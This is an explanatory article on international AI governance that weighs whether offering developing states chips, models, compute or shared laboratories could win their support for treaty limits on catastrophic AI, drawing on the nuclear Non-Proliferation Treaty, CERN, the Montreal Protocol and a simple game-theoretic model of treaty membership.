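# Offering developing states access to AI in exchange for support of catastrophic-risk limits

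## What an access-for-limits bargain is

An access-for-limits bargain is an international agreement in which states accept restrictions on a dangerous technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits. The best-known example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), under which most states gave up any claim to nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise of help with civil nuclear technology. Several proposals for governing AI copy that exchange. Frontier states (chiefly the United States and China), which host the developers of the most capable AI systems, would give other states access to part of the technology. In return, developing states, the low- and middle-income countries that do not build such systems, would support strict limits on AI that could cause mass harm or escape human control.

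A promise of access could win developing states' support for catastrophic-risk limits, loosen those limits, or do both. A government with no advanced AI industry may see no benefit to itself in a ban, and access could give it a reason to support one. But the states and companies that promise access would owe other countries chips, models or money. Delivering these could give more actors dangerous capabilities, or give all the negotiating parties a reason to set looser limits.

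### The nuclear original

In *Atoms for Peace*, a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and fissile material to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity generation, above all in the "power-starved areas of the world". Later writers often treat the speech as offering a trade. For example, Pakistan's *Express Tribune* called it a bargain in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an article about whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it.

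The speech did not propose this trade. Eisenhower did not ask the recipients to renounce weapons, and he saw it as an advantage that the plan could start before countries had agreed on worldwide inspection. The exchange of limits for access developed later. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

The treaty divides its members in two. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Four articles carry most of the exchange, in the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*:

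- Article II: non-nuclear states undertake not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, and not to seek or receive help in making them.
- Article III: non-nuclear states accept IAEA safeguards, meaning outside verification, on all fissile material in their peaceful programmes. All members undertake to supply such material, and the equipment for producing it, to non-nuclear states only under those safeguards.
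- Article IV: all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those able to help must also co-operate in developing peaceful uses, with due regard for "the needs of the developing areas of the world".
- Article VI: all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards disarmament.

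Some of these obligations are stricter than others. Article II is a flat prohibition, and an inspector can find a breach of it. Articles IV and VI oblige states to facilitate, co-operate and negotiate, but not to deliver a specific result, so no member is owed a set number of reactors. The right in Article IV also holds only "in conformity with Articles I and II", so access depends on keeping to the limit, which the literature on such bargains calls conditionality.

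The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits the spread of nuclear explosive devices but lets members trade even the equipment for producing fissile material, provided that safeguards apply. Article III adds that safeguards should avoid hampering members' economic or technological development. The treaty therefore permits peaceful activities that come very close to forbidden ones. Anyone who copies it for AI has to decide how close permitted activities may come to forbidden ones in that field.

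Article V, on peaceful nuclear explosions, is less well known and perhaps more instructive. In the 1960s governments thought such explosions might have civil uses, and the treaty promised non-nuclear states the benefits at the lowest possible charge, excluding research and development costs. Article I barred the nuclear powers from handing over the devices or control of them, so a recipient could have the benefits of an explosion without holding the device. A company that sells the use of an AI model over the internet but keeps the model on its own machines works in roughly the same way.

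Some AI proposals copy the nuclear institutions wholesale. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) pairs an international AI agency, which would develop safeguards and monitor compliance, with a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict non-members' access to the most advanced AI chips. In this plan, access is mainly something a state loses by staying out. Other proposals, such as Cullen O'Keefe's Chips for Peace (2024), emphasize what a state gains by joining.

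### What there is to share

It is less obvious what a frontier state could offer than it was for Eisenhower, who had uranium. The fullest list is in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The paper defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits. It sorts the options by what is shared: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, or the money that AI earns.

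Development resources include compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI systems), data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. For example, several states could jointly fund a pool of compute that developers in poorer countries could use, much as states jointly funded particle physics at CERN.

Offering access to AI systems can simply mean lowering the price. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries. A company could instead set its price by region, as streaming services already do. But Dennis and colleagues warned that users could get around regional prices with virtual private networks, and pointed to reports that some leading AI developers were operating at a loss.

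The Windfall Clause is an example of sharing financial proceeds. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, possibly a noticeable fraction of the world's output. They would make the promise before earning such profits, when it costs them little to do so.

Each kind of benefit affects a limit differently. Compute is an input to building AI, so a state that receives enough of it gains the ability that a limit on building restrains. A supplier can cut off compute rented through the cloud, but delivered chips are hard to get back. Access to models also varies in how easily it can be withdrawn. Under structured access, people use a model through a service, and the provider can filter, monitor or end that use. Open weights are trained parameters that the developer publishes, so anyone can run and alter them and nobody can recall them.

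Money looks the safest of the three, though a government can spend it on chips. Clare, Manning and Dennis, summarising the same research, point out that cash may do little for a country that wants a part in developing AI. Any of these gifts can also do more for the giver's publicity than for the recipient, because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection and compute is of limited use without engineers and data.

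### Where the line falls

The other half of the bargain is a catastrophic line, an agreed point beyond which no one may build, release or use an AI system because it could cause mass harm or escape human control. A line on building prevents the system from being created at all, while a line on release allows a developer to build it and even use it internally, but not to provide it to others.

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs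 would be unrestricted. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, so they set the ceiling low.

A limit on AI development does not have to be a number. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. In November 2026 its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, calling in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

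Release comes later in a system's life and calls for different precautions. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI sets out separate protections for research, use by its own staff and public release. Containment matters most during research, while misuse by outsiders becomes a central worry only at public release. Limits could also cover how systems are used. An interviewee in CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* wanted a treaty to rest partly on a clear list of prohibited uses and behaviours.

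Whether a limit applies to building AI systems or only to releasing them affects what the parties to an access bargain have to negotiate. If a limit on building holds everywhere, nobody has a system above it to share or withhold, and the United States faces the same limit as Kenya. If the limit covers only release, developers can still build and keep systems above it. Developing states would then be promising to go without something that a few companies and their governments still have, and a promise of "access to AI" would raise the question of whether it includes those systems.

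### Tighter and looser

A limit can be tighter or looser depending on the capability level at which it applies, how many states it binds, and how well it is enforced. People who disagree about access bargains sometimes have different bargains in mind.

Suppose that the United States and China ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Sixty developing states offer to join if the ceiling rises to 10^25, because they want room to train national models, and the two powers accept. The agreement now binds sixty-two states instead of two, but its limit is looser. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The old limit prohibited runs of that size, but the new one allows them for every member, including the United States and China.

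Whether this was a good trade depends on how dangerous systems between the two ceilings are and on what the sixty states would have done without the agreement. If none of them could have trained above the old ceiling, the powers raised it tenfold in exchange for signatures that changed nobody's behaviour. If several were about to host training runs above the old ceiling, raising it may have been worthwhile.

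The cap can also become less effective without any negotiation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a cap on training compute does not stop progress, since better data and algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. A cap that stays at 10^24 operations for five years therefore permits more capable systems in the fifth year than in the first. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want restrictions on some AI research alongside the cap. Finke also notes that raising the cap far enough, through repeated increases, amounts to ending the agreement.

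Sharing hardware affects how the limits are enforced. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require any concentration of chips larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. A data centre that a frontier state builds abroad as its side of the bargain could be one of these facilities. If the host later turned the inspectors away, it could use the donated equipment to break the rules.

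### Why developing states' support might matter

AI is concentrated in very few countries. Dennis and colleagues describe the United States and China as holding far more computing power than any other country, and Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. So it is fair to ask why anyone should offer access in exchange for the support of, say, Kenya or Bangladesh.

Developing states could offer, among other things, their votes in the UN General Assembly, where each state has one vote and they are the majority. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, backed by more than 300 prominent figures and over 90 organisations, asks for international prohibitions, and the interviewee in CIVICUS Lens described a UN resolution as one way to open negotiations on a binding treaty. Developing states could launch those negotiations through the General Assembly, but they could not make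 the United States or China sign the resulting treaty.

Legitimacy is a less tangible reason to offer access. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) relays the criticism that a club of advanced states may deepen global stratification, which critics also say of the nuclear regime. At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the Secretary-General called for wider access and for an agreement "worthy of global trust", according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. It is unclear how much legitimacy improves compliance, but a rule that most governments see as imposed by others is at least harder to enforce on their territory.

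Territory matters more concretely, because large training runs need data centres, and a state that hosts them can admit inspectors or refuse. A state outside the agreement could also become a haven for developers who want to escape it. Scher and colleagues think that a US–Chinese halt without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years before the next closest actor caught up. Finke worries about an outsider obtaining enough chips for a training run at the agreed ceiling. The fastest frontier data centre build so far took around four months, so the signatories might have little warning. Few developing states could carry out a run that large today with their own money and engineers. The danger from havens is mostly that foreign developers will move in, or that training will become cheap enough for many more states to do it.

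Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state through its influence and through growing alarm about AI. They list access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as one possible inducement, and would reserve sanctions for states that hold out. If they are right, developing states' support matters but would take fairly little access to win, and the frontier states would have little reason to promise anything that makes the limits harder to maintain.

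## The case that access buys support for strict limits

Scher and colleagues expect most states to join a limit led by the United States and China, even if nobody promises them much. Others think access has to be part of the deal from the start, because a government that gains nothing from frontier AI has little reason to help restrict it. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) made this case to the United States and its democratic allies. He proposed three commitments that he expects to strengthen one another.

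### Regulate, share, deny

Under the first commitment, members would require any frontier AI system that a company develops or deploys on their territory to meet common safety standards. These standards would cover only catastrophic risks. O'Keefe has in mind people using AI to make weapons such as engineered pathogens, and people losing control of AI agents. Each government could treat models without dangerous capabilities as it liked. For models with such capabilities, rules would determine whether and how the developer may deploy them. He expects basic safeguards and ordinary law enforcement to be enough in many cases.

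A central body would write the standards, and each member would put them into its own law. Inspectors from that body and from other member states would check the results. These standards would be a milder limit than the training ban Scher and colleagues want, so a state that joins gives up less and might ask for less in return.

The second commitment would require the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI to fund programmes that spread the gains, especially to members in the Global South. These shared benefits compensate members for the burdens of regulation and export controls, and make the whole arrangement easier to defend as fair.

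O'Keefe wants the recipients "in the driver's seat", deciding which benefits are worth having and helping to shape the rest of the agreement from the beginning. One government might choose subsidised use of released models, while another might prefer help adapting models to local needs, reserved computing capacity to run them, training for its engineers, or cash. His reason for being generous is practical. Many people in the Global South think that the International Atomic Energy Agency's benefit programmes fell short of their promises, and a government that dislikes the American offer can turn to China, which offers technology on looser terms.

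He admits that nobody yet knows what an attractive and fair scheme would look like. He also warns that a badly designed one would let a member leave and keep the chips or model weights it had received.

Under the third commitment, members would deny frontier technology to non-members. They would coordinate export controls on AI chips, and might extend them to large amounts of cloud computing and to the weights of dangerous models. Non-members could use high-risk systems only on terms the members set together. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

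O'Keefe thinks the whole agreement depends on this power to exclude. In 2024 the United States and its allies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. He concedes that the plan would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and stayed out of the agreement.

The case is strongest when the second and third commitments are combined. If members shared benefits but withheld nothing from non-members, a government could often get something similar without joining. If members only withheld access, governments would have strong reason to resent the rules and look for another supplier. When members do both, a government has to compare membership with exclusion, and exclusion may be much worse than its current position.

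### A narrow limit and a wide membership

*Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) starts from a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Stauffacher, who writes for the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, would bring these countries in by asking very little of them.

His model is the banking reform that followed the crisis of 2008. Regulators agreed on common standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system, and left other banks to national rules. For AI he proposes three layers:

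- a binding core for extreme risks, namely loss of human control and the misuse of advanced AI for biological, cyber or military harm;
- voluntary technical cooperation, such as shared testing methods and common formats for reporting incidents;
- full national discretion over everything else, including data policy, rules on content and industrial strategy.

The core would apply to systems trained with more than roughly 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond the previous state of the art. Under a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, developers using the amount of training compute at the bottom of Stauffacher's range were only asked to report what they were doing. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found training thresholds between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP in earlier proposals for international agreements. Measured by capability,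 Stauffacher's limit is therefore looser than any they list, but it would be strict in its reach because it could bind nearly every state. He also wants the threshold reviewed regularly because algorithms keep improving.

Few developing states will come anywhere near a 10^26 FLOP training run soon, and Stauffacher argues that avoiding catastrophe does not meaningfully constrain any country's development. But he thinks access "decides everything", because most nations will refuse a binding regime if the countries that already have the technology appear to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". A government that could not afford a training run of that size this decade may still object to a treaty that puts all future runs under foreign supervision.

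So he wants governments to negotiate the limit and the access as a single bargain, in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He concludes from the nuclear precedent that access must be "real, funded, and early, rather than a promissory note". His cheapest proposal is to help countries adapt existing open models to their own languages, legal systems, farming and health care, which he thinks would deliver most of the developmental value at a fraction of the cost. He also wants neighbouring countries to pool computing facilities, and development banks to fund open models as public infrastructure. His example of such a model is Apertus, for which two Swiss universities published the weights, the data and the training method.

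An open model such as Apertus is hard to offer in exchange for support, though, because anyone can download it, including a government that has refused to sign. Publishing such a model may make the treaty look fairer, but it gives no state a reason to join. Only the parts of the offer that cost money for each recipient, such as regional computing centres and grants for adapting models, could go to members alone.

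### Trade, chips and models as levers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to give governments a reason to sign an agreement. An International AI Organization would certify whole countries rather than companies. To be certified, a state might have to license training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the firms that carry them out, and data centres with more than 1,000 high-end chips. Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and would not sell those states chips or models.

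Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines but does not impose penalties. If the US regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States, and governments comply because they want their airlines to have those routes.

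In the stronger version of the scheme, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to others. Here the restrictions would apply automatically, and governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if a large market left, others could follow. They cite a study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that treaties enforced through trade or finance were the most likely to achieve their aims. This finding supports the scheme only in part, because governments may accept trade penalties mainly where they already agree on the goal.

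The scheme would require little of a poor country, especially if the new organisation monitored AI firms on its behalf. How much the country would lose by staying out depends on what it exports. The import ban would hurt a coffee exporter less than a country that relies on call centres and outsourced software, although the difference will shrink as AI enters more supply chains.

Haydn Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, relies on access to a single product, advanced AI chips. A state shut out for failing to meet the agreement's safeguards could buy the chips again once it complied. The controls would apply to few goods, since these chips are roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They would also need active help from only a few producers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

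Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within months or a few years. A country that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep buying, so suppliers still have leverage after the first delivery. He also expects members to cut off any "compute haven" that attracts developers with lax rules.

Belfield concedes that the agreement would encourage smuggling, that China might see it as hostile, and that critics could call it unequal, as they do the nuclear treaty. Among chip importers, he expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. Most developing states do not buy frontier chips in bulk, so the threat of losing them would have little effect on a country like Malawi. Such a country might instead gain from another part of Belfield's plan, in which the agency would also share access to frontier AI and help countries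 build skills and computing infrastructure.

Frontier states could also offer access to models. The US government, for example, might give allied states monitored access to unreleased frontier models and ask them in return to stop weaponised AI from spreading through their territory. Conditions are easy to attach to such access because the provider can withdraw it. But the provider could also withdraw it for reasons unrelated to the agreement, which makes the offer less credible. A country that gives up a serious AI programme would probably want more than the use of somebody else's model. It might ask for a vote on how the model is developed and deployed, which would transfer power as well as benefits. Few developing states have such a programme to give up, so the use of good models might be enough for them.

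Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described an exchange that would not require anyone to limit dangerous AI, although some people cite him in support of access bargains. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a coalition of democracies that secures its chip supply, scales up AI quickly and keeps key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace. The method is the same as O'Keefe's, since it combines an offer with exclusion, but the recipients would be backing one side in a contest. A coalition that needs to scale quickly might even find a strict limit inconvenient. If frontier states use their offers to win allies, they will have less left to offer in exchange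 for support for limits.

### When joining is worth it

A simple inequality shows how these levers work. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the proposals. A state joins if

p(B − A) > C − S

Here B is the value to the state of the AI access it would get under the bargain, and A is the value of the access it would have if it stayed out. p is the state's estimate of the probability that the other side will keep its promise. C is what the state loses by accepting the limit, and S is the value to the state of the extra safety that its own participation produces.

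The inequality comes from comparing the two choices. A state that stays out has A. A state that joins gets B with probability p and A otherwise, and it bears C and gains S whether or not it gets B. The net gain from joining is therefore p(B − A) − C + S, and the state joins if this is positive. The safety that other states create by joining is left out because this state enjoys it whether or not it joins.

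Suppose that C = 3, S = 1 and B = 10. The left side then has to exceed 2.

- If A = 3, the bargain adds 7 to what the state would have anyway, and p must be above 2/7, or about 0.29.
- If A = 6, the bargain adds 4, and p must be above 0.5.
- If A = 9, the bargain adds only 1. Even a promise that is certain to be kept cannot make joining worthwhile.

The frontier states offer the same package, worth 10, in all three cases, but only the access that a state would not otherwise have wins support. A donor may spend heavily on cheap subscriptions and gain no support if companies were about to cut their prices in that country anyway. Chinese technology on easy terms raises A, and so does every good open-weight model.

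The proposals change different terms of the inequality. Stauffacher's narrow core keeps C low, and the early funding he demands would raise p. The proposal by Trager and colleagues would also lower C, because firms would be monitored on behalf of governments that cannot do it themselves. If C falls below S, the state should join even if it gets nothing in return, which is close to what Scher and colleagues expect once alarm about AI has grown.

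Export controls and import bans lower A, the value of a state's outside option. No promise could persuade the state with A = 9, but if a chip and trade embargo on non-members cuts its outside option to 5, it will join if p is above 0.4, without being offered anything more. Even if the others keep their promise in full, it ends up with 10 − 3 + 1 = 8, less than the 9 it had before the embargo. It has signed because the alternative got worse, so the frontier states would be unwise to rely on its goodwill when inspectors arrive or a rival supplier makes an offer.

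The inequality treats the promise as either kept or broken, though a government might receive half of what it was owed. It also assumes that a state stays bound by the limit after the promise is broken. If the state could leave, it would accept a lower p. Nobody can measure B and A in common units. The inequality is therefore useful mainly for asking how much of any offer is new.

### Why a small state gains so little safety by joining

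S was set at 1 above, and for many states it would be even lower. A country with no large data centres hardly changes the risk of a catastrophe by accepting a limit. Even when its decision matters, as it might for a possible haven, the whole world shares the extra safety and the country gets only a small part of the benefit. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they say someone is free riding when they enjoy it but leave others to provide it.

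In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) worked out how this affects treaties. In his model, every country gains from each country that cooperates, whether or not it cooperates itself, but a country that cooperates also gives something up. In the simplest case, using the values above, each cooperating state provides one unit of safety to every state, itself included, and gives up the equivalent of three units.

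If ten states all keep the limit, each gets 10 − 3 = 7. If one drops out, it gets 9, because it still benefits from the safety the other nine provide but no longer bears the burden of the limit. It gains 2 by leaving, which is again C − S. The nine could threaten to abandon the limit if any state leaves, but the threat isn't credible, because each of them would get 9 − 3 = 6 by keeping the limit and nothing by abandoning it.

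With four states, the threat works. Each state gets 1 while all four cooperate. If one leaves, the other three each get 3 − 3 = 0, so they lose nothing by giving up too. A state considering leaving knows this, so it stays.

Barrett concluded that a treaty can sustain full cooperation among nearly all the world's states only when the total gains from cooperating are small. A limit on catastrophic AI looks like the opposite case, with very large gains and almost 200 countries. He also found that the hard part is getting states to join, and that once a treaty does this, it can also enforce compliance with no added difficulty. But he assumes that all countries are identical, and in AI they are far from it. Two or three frontier states could prevent most of the danger for some years even if no other state signed.

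Side payments, in which some members compensate others, are the natural answer to free riding. In the ten-state example, the tenth state loses 2 on balance by joining, while the other nine gain 9 between them. They could give it 3, and all ten would be better off. This is the core economic argument for an access bargain, and it gives the frontier states a selfish reason to be generous. It also implies that they should pay most to the countries whose joining reduces the danger most, such as those with cheap power and room for data centres. A country whose joining makes almost no difference to anyone's safety can offer little in return except its vote and its good opinion.

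The payers can free-ride too, since each would rather that another paid. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, therefore warned that where a treaty needs credible enforcement, compensation by itself has "virtually no effect on the outcomes that can be sustained". He was thinking partly of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Payments made membership attractive to poor countries, but in Barrett's account they also shifted the difficulty from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions towards getting them to pay.

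The protocol also restricted trade between members and non-members. India at first refused to join because it planned to make and use more of the chemicals. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, it signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the phase-out. In the terms used above, the restrictions lowered A and the payments raised B. We cannot tell from India's decision which mattered more.

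Trade restrictions also gain force as a treaty grows, because outsiders have fewer countries left to trade with. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing. An AI agreement with the same design would have to offer the most to its first developing members, while A is still high. Later members might accept much less. This could cause resentment, particularly if governments learned to hold out for a better offer.

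The chance that rich states will deliver enters the inequality as p. If a government puts that chance at one in five, the package worth 10 no longer wins over even the state with A = 3, because 0.2 × 7 is only 1.4. Delivering everything in advance would remove that doubt, but the suppliers would then have to trust the recipient to stay in the agreement. Regular deliveries would expose both sides to less risk. If a frontier state renewed a country's supply of chips or its use of models every year, the recipient could abandon the limit if deliveries stopped, and the supplier could stop delivering if the recipient broke the limit. Chips suit this arrangement unusually well because, as Belfield points out, last year's delivery soon loses its value.

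## Joint laboratories and shared compute as the thing offered

Even with yearly deliveries, a recipient depends on its supplier. Under some proposals, the recipient would therefore become part-owner of a laboratory or computing centre that several states set up together. Each state would have a say in what the facility builds and who may use it. A government that doubts a foreign company's promise may have more faith in an institution whose budget it votes on.

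Joint ownership also eases O'Keefe's worry that a member could leave and keep its chips. Yugoslavia left CERN, the European particle physics laboratory in Geneva, in 1961 and Spain left in 1969, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. The accelerators stayed where they were. A shared computing centre would also stay in place, as long as its host remained a member.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches an early version of this idea, called the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would jointly buy or develop advanced AI for countries that commercial developers serve badly. One of the paper's models is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. More speculatively, the paper suggests offering membership to states that agree to regulate AI more strictly or to restrict its military use.

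They also saw that the Collaborative, which would succeed only by spreading advanced AI, could spread dangerous systems as well if the most powerful ones are general-purpose and easy to copy. It might have to turn away states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that have already joined the agreement on limits.

### What CERN's members share

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. CERN now has 25 members, all of them European except Israel, and they pay according to national income. They owe a total of 1.23 billion Swiss francs in 2026, and CERN lists Germany's share as 20.4 per cent, the United Kingdom's as 15.1 and France's as 13.0. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia, whose share is 0.17 per cent. Each member has one vote on the governing council regardless of what it pays, and the council decides most matters by simple majority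 but aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*.

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out military work and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. A new member needs every existing member's consent and must pay towards equipment that the others have already bought.

Brazil, India and Pakistan are associate members of CERN, which charges them a reduced rate but gives them no vote. India's payment for 2026 is 18.9 million Swiss francs, more than that of Portugal or Romania, both of which have a vote. India can use the machines but has little control over them, which is roughly the problem part-ownership is supposed to address.

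CERN's way of sharing costs would suit AI well, because frontier training is also too expensive for most countries alone. Its equal votes and published results would be much harder to copy. Large funders such as Germany can probably accept them because particle collisions have no obvious military use and little commercial value. A laboratory working close to a catastrophic-risk limit would have to keep its models secret, and its largest funders would be very unlikely to let a simple majority decide when to release them. CERN's convention also leaves everyone free to build a rival collider, so it has no equivalent of the limit that developing states would be asked to support.

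### Three plans for a "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, points out that a project could replace existing AI developers or work alongside them, and that such choices may lead to very different outcomes. Three versions are especially relevant to an access bargain:

- **One world laboratory.** Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose a single international laboratory for advanced AI and a ban on developing it anywhere else.
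- **A joint competitor.** Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025, want mid-sized economies to build frontier models together. They summarise the plan on the OECD's AI policy site, in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*
- **Public compute.** Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries have called for "a global facility for public compute".

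| | MAGIC | Blueprint | Public compute facility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any state, but only vetted experts do the most advanced research | Mid-sized economies with chips, researchers or data to pool | Researchers from developing countries may use it |
| Who pays | Member states together, on no fixed scale | Partners, in money or in kind | Unsettled, though the groups want richer countries to bear more |
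| Who holds the weights | The laboratory | Each partner, if it runs the model itself | Presumably whoever trains a model there |
| What a poor member receives | Scientific results, and later a share of economic gains | Little, unless it has something to pool | Computing time |
| Limit accepted | No training above about 10^24 FLOP outside the laboratory | None in the published summary | No catastrophic line, but a moratorium on some uses |

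### One laboratory and a ban elsewhere

Under MAGIC, signatories would order cloud companies to block any training run above a compute ceiling. Hausenloy and colleagues set the ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, the same figure Scher and colleagues later chose, and it would come down as algorithms improved. Signatories would also withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states that refused to sign or broke the rules.

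The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and might be in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would first build systems that were provably safe but no more capable than existing ones. It would move slowly on to stronger systems only if that worked, and it would stop whenever it could not prove that a system was safe.

This arrangement would be much easier to supervise than dozens of licensed developers. Any large training run elsewhere would be illegal, so an inspector who found one would not have to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. But the paper dates from 2023, and developers have since trained models such as DeepSeek-R1 with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights. People could still download those models even if a ban today stopped anyone from repeating the training runs.

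Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits for a poor country that signs to be scientific discoveries, perhaps medical ones that build on AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it, but non-members would probably get it too. To keep some benefits exclusive, Ho and colleagues suggest that a joint safety laboratory could publish its safety findings but license its commercial inventions cheaply to members. That might work for software, but refusing a cancer drug to patients because their government had not signed a treaty on AI would be hard to defend.

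A developing state would also gain some influence over AI development, which Hausenloy and colleagues regard as a core incentive to join. They concede, however, that wide participation conflicts with security. They would let every state take part in the ban but restrict the most sensitive research to people who pass checks on expertise, conflicts of interest and security. A small state could therefore part-own the laboratory without having any scientists cleared for that research. The laboratory would also vet its findings before sharing them with signatories.

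The ceiling binds everyone except the laboratory, so MAGIC's overall strictness depends on how the laboratory behaves. Its owners would have a reason to rush its work. Hausenloy and colleagues foresee the laboratory moving from narrow scientific work to general-purpose systems that automate a large part of the economy, with members sharing the gains. A government that had waited ten years for its share might be tempted to accept a weak proof of safety. A single laboratory would also have no rival researchers to spot its mistakes. A network of up to ten coordinated laboratories would reduce that problem but be harder to secure.

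Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would agree to this. At least one leading developer is sympathetic to part of the idea. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would probably favour a pause if every other big company were willing, and that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as human-level AI approached.

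### A new competitor at the frontier

Martinet and colleagues worry less about dangerous AI than about who owns it. By their figures, the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 and the European Union 5. They think a mid-sized country must now either depend on foreign systems, which the owner may restrict, or use less AI and fall behind. They think such countries could escape this choice by pooling their resources. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

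Their summary compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Partners would share the high fixed cost of training, and each would then run the finished model on its own machines for its own citizens. This is the most reliable form of access in any of the three plans, because no foreign supplier can switch the model off. However, the weights would be kept in several countries and could be stolen from any of them, and a partner that quit the project could keep its copy.

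*EU needs a CERN moment*, from the European think tank CFG, puts the cost of a world-class AI developer at €30–35 billion over three years, or about eight times CERN's budget each year. If partners split this using CERN's scale of contributions, Germany would pay a little over €2 billion a year and Estonia less than €20 million. A poor country might be able to afford dues like Estonia's, but the other partners would have little reason to admit it. India is a more plausible member because it has far more engineers to offer, and K. VijayRaghavan, a former chief scientific adviser to its government, co-wrote the Blueprint.

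Such a project would add a frontier developer, and the existing ones might speed up in response, a possibility economists have studied in formal models of AI races. It would also change what its owners want from negotiations over a limit. In the earlier example, sixty states asked for a higher ceiling because they hoped to train national models one day. A government already spending €2 billion a year on a half-finished model would have a far stronger reason to oppose a ceiling that the model would exceed.

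The project would also weaken the frontier states' bargaining position. A country with its own frontier model has a better alternative to a deal. Chip controls depend on the cooperation of a few countries, including the Netherlands and South Korea, and if those two joined, they would have a competing project of their own to supply.

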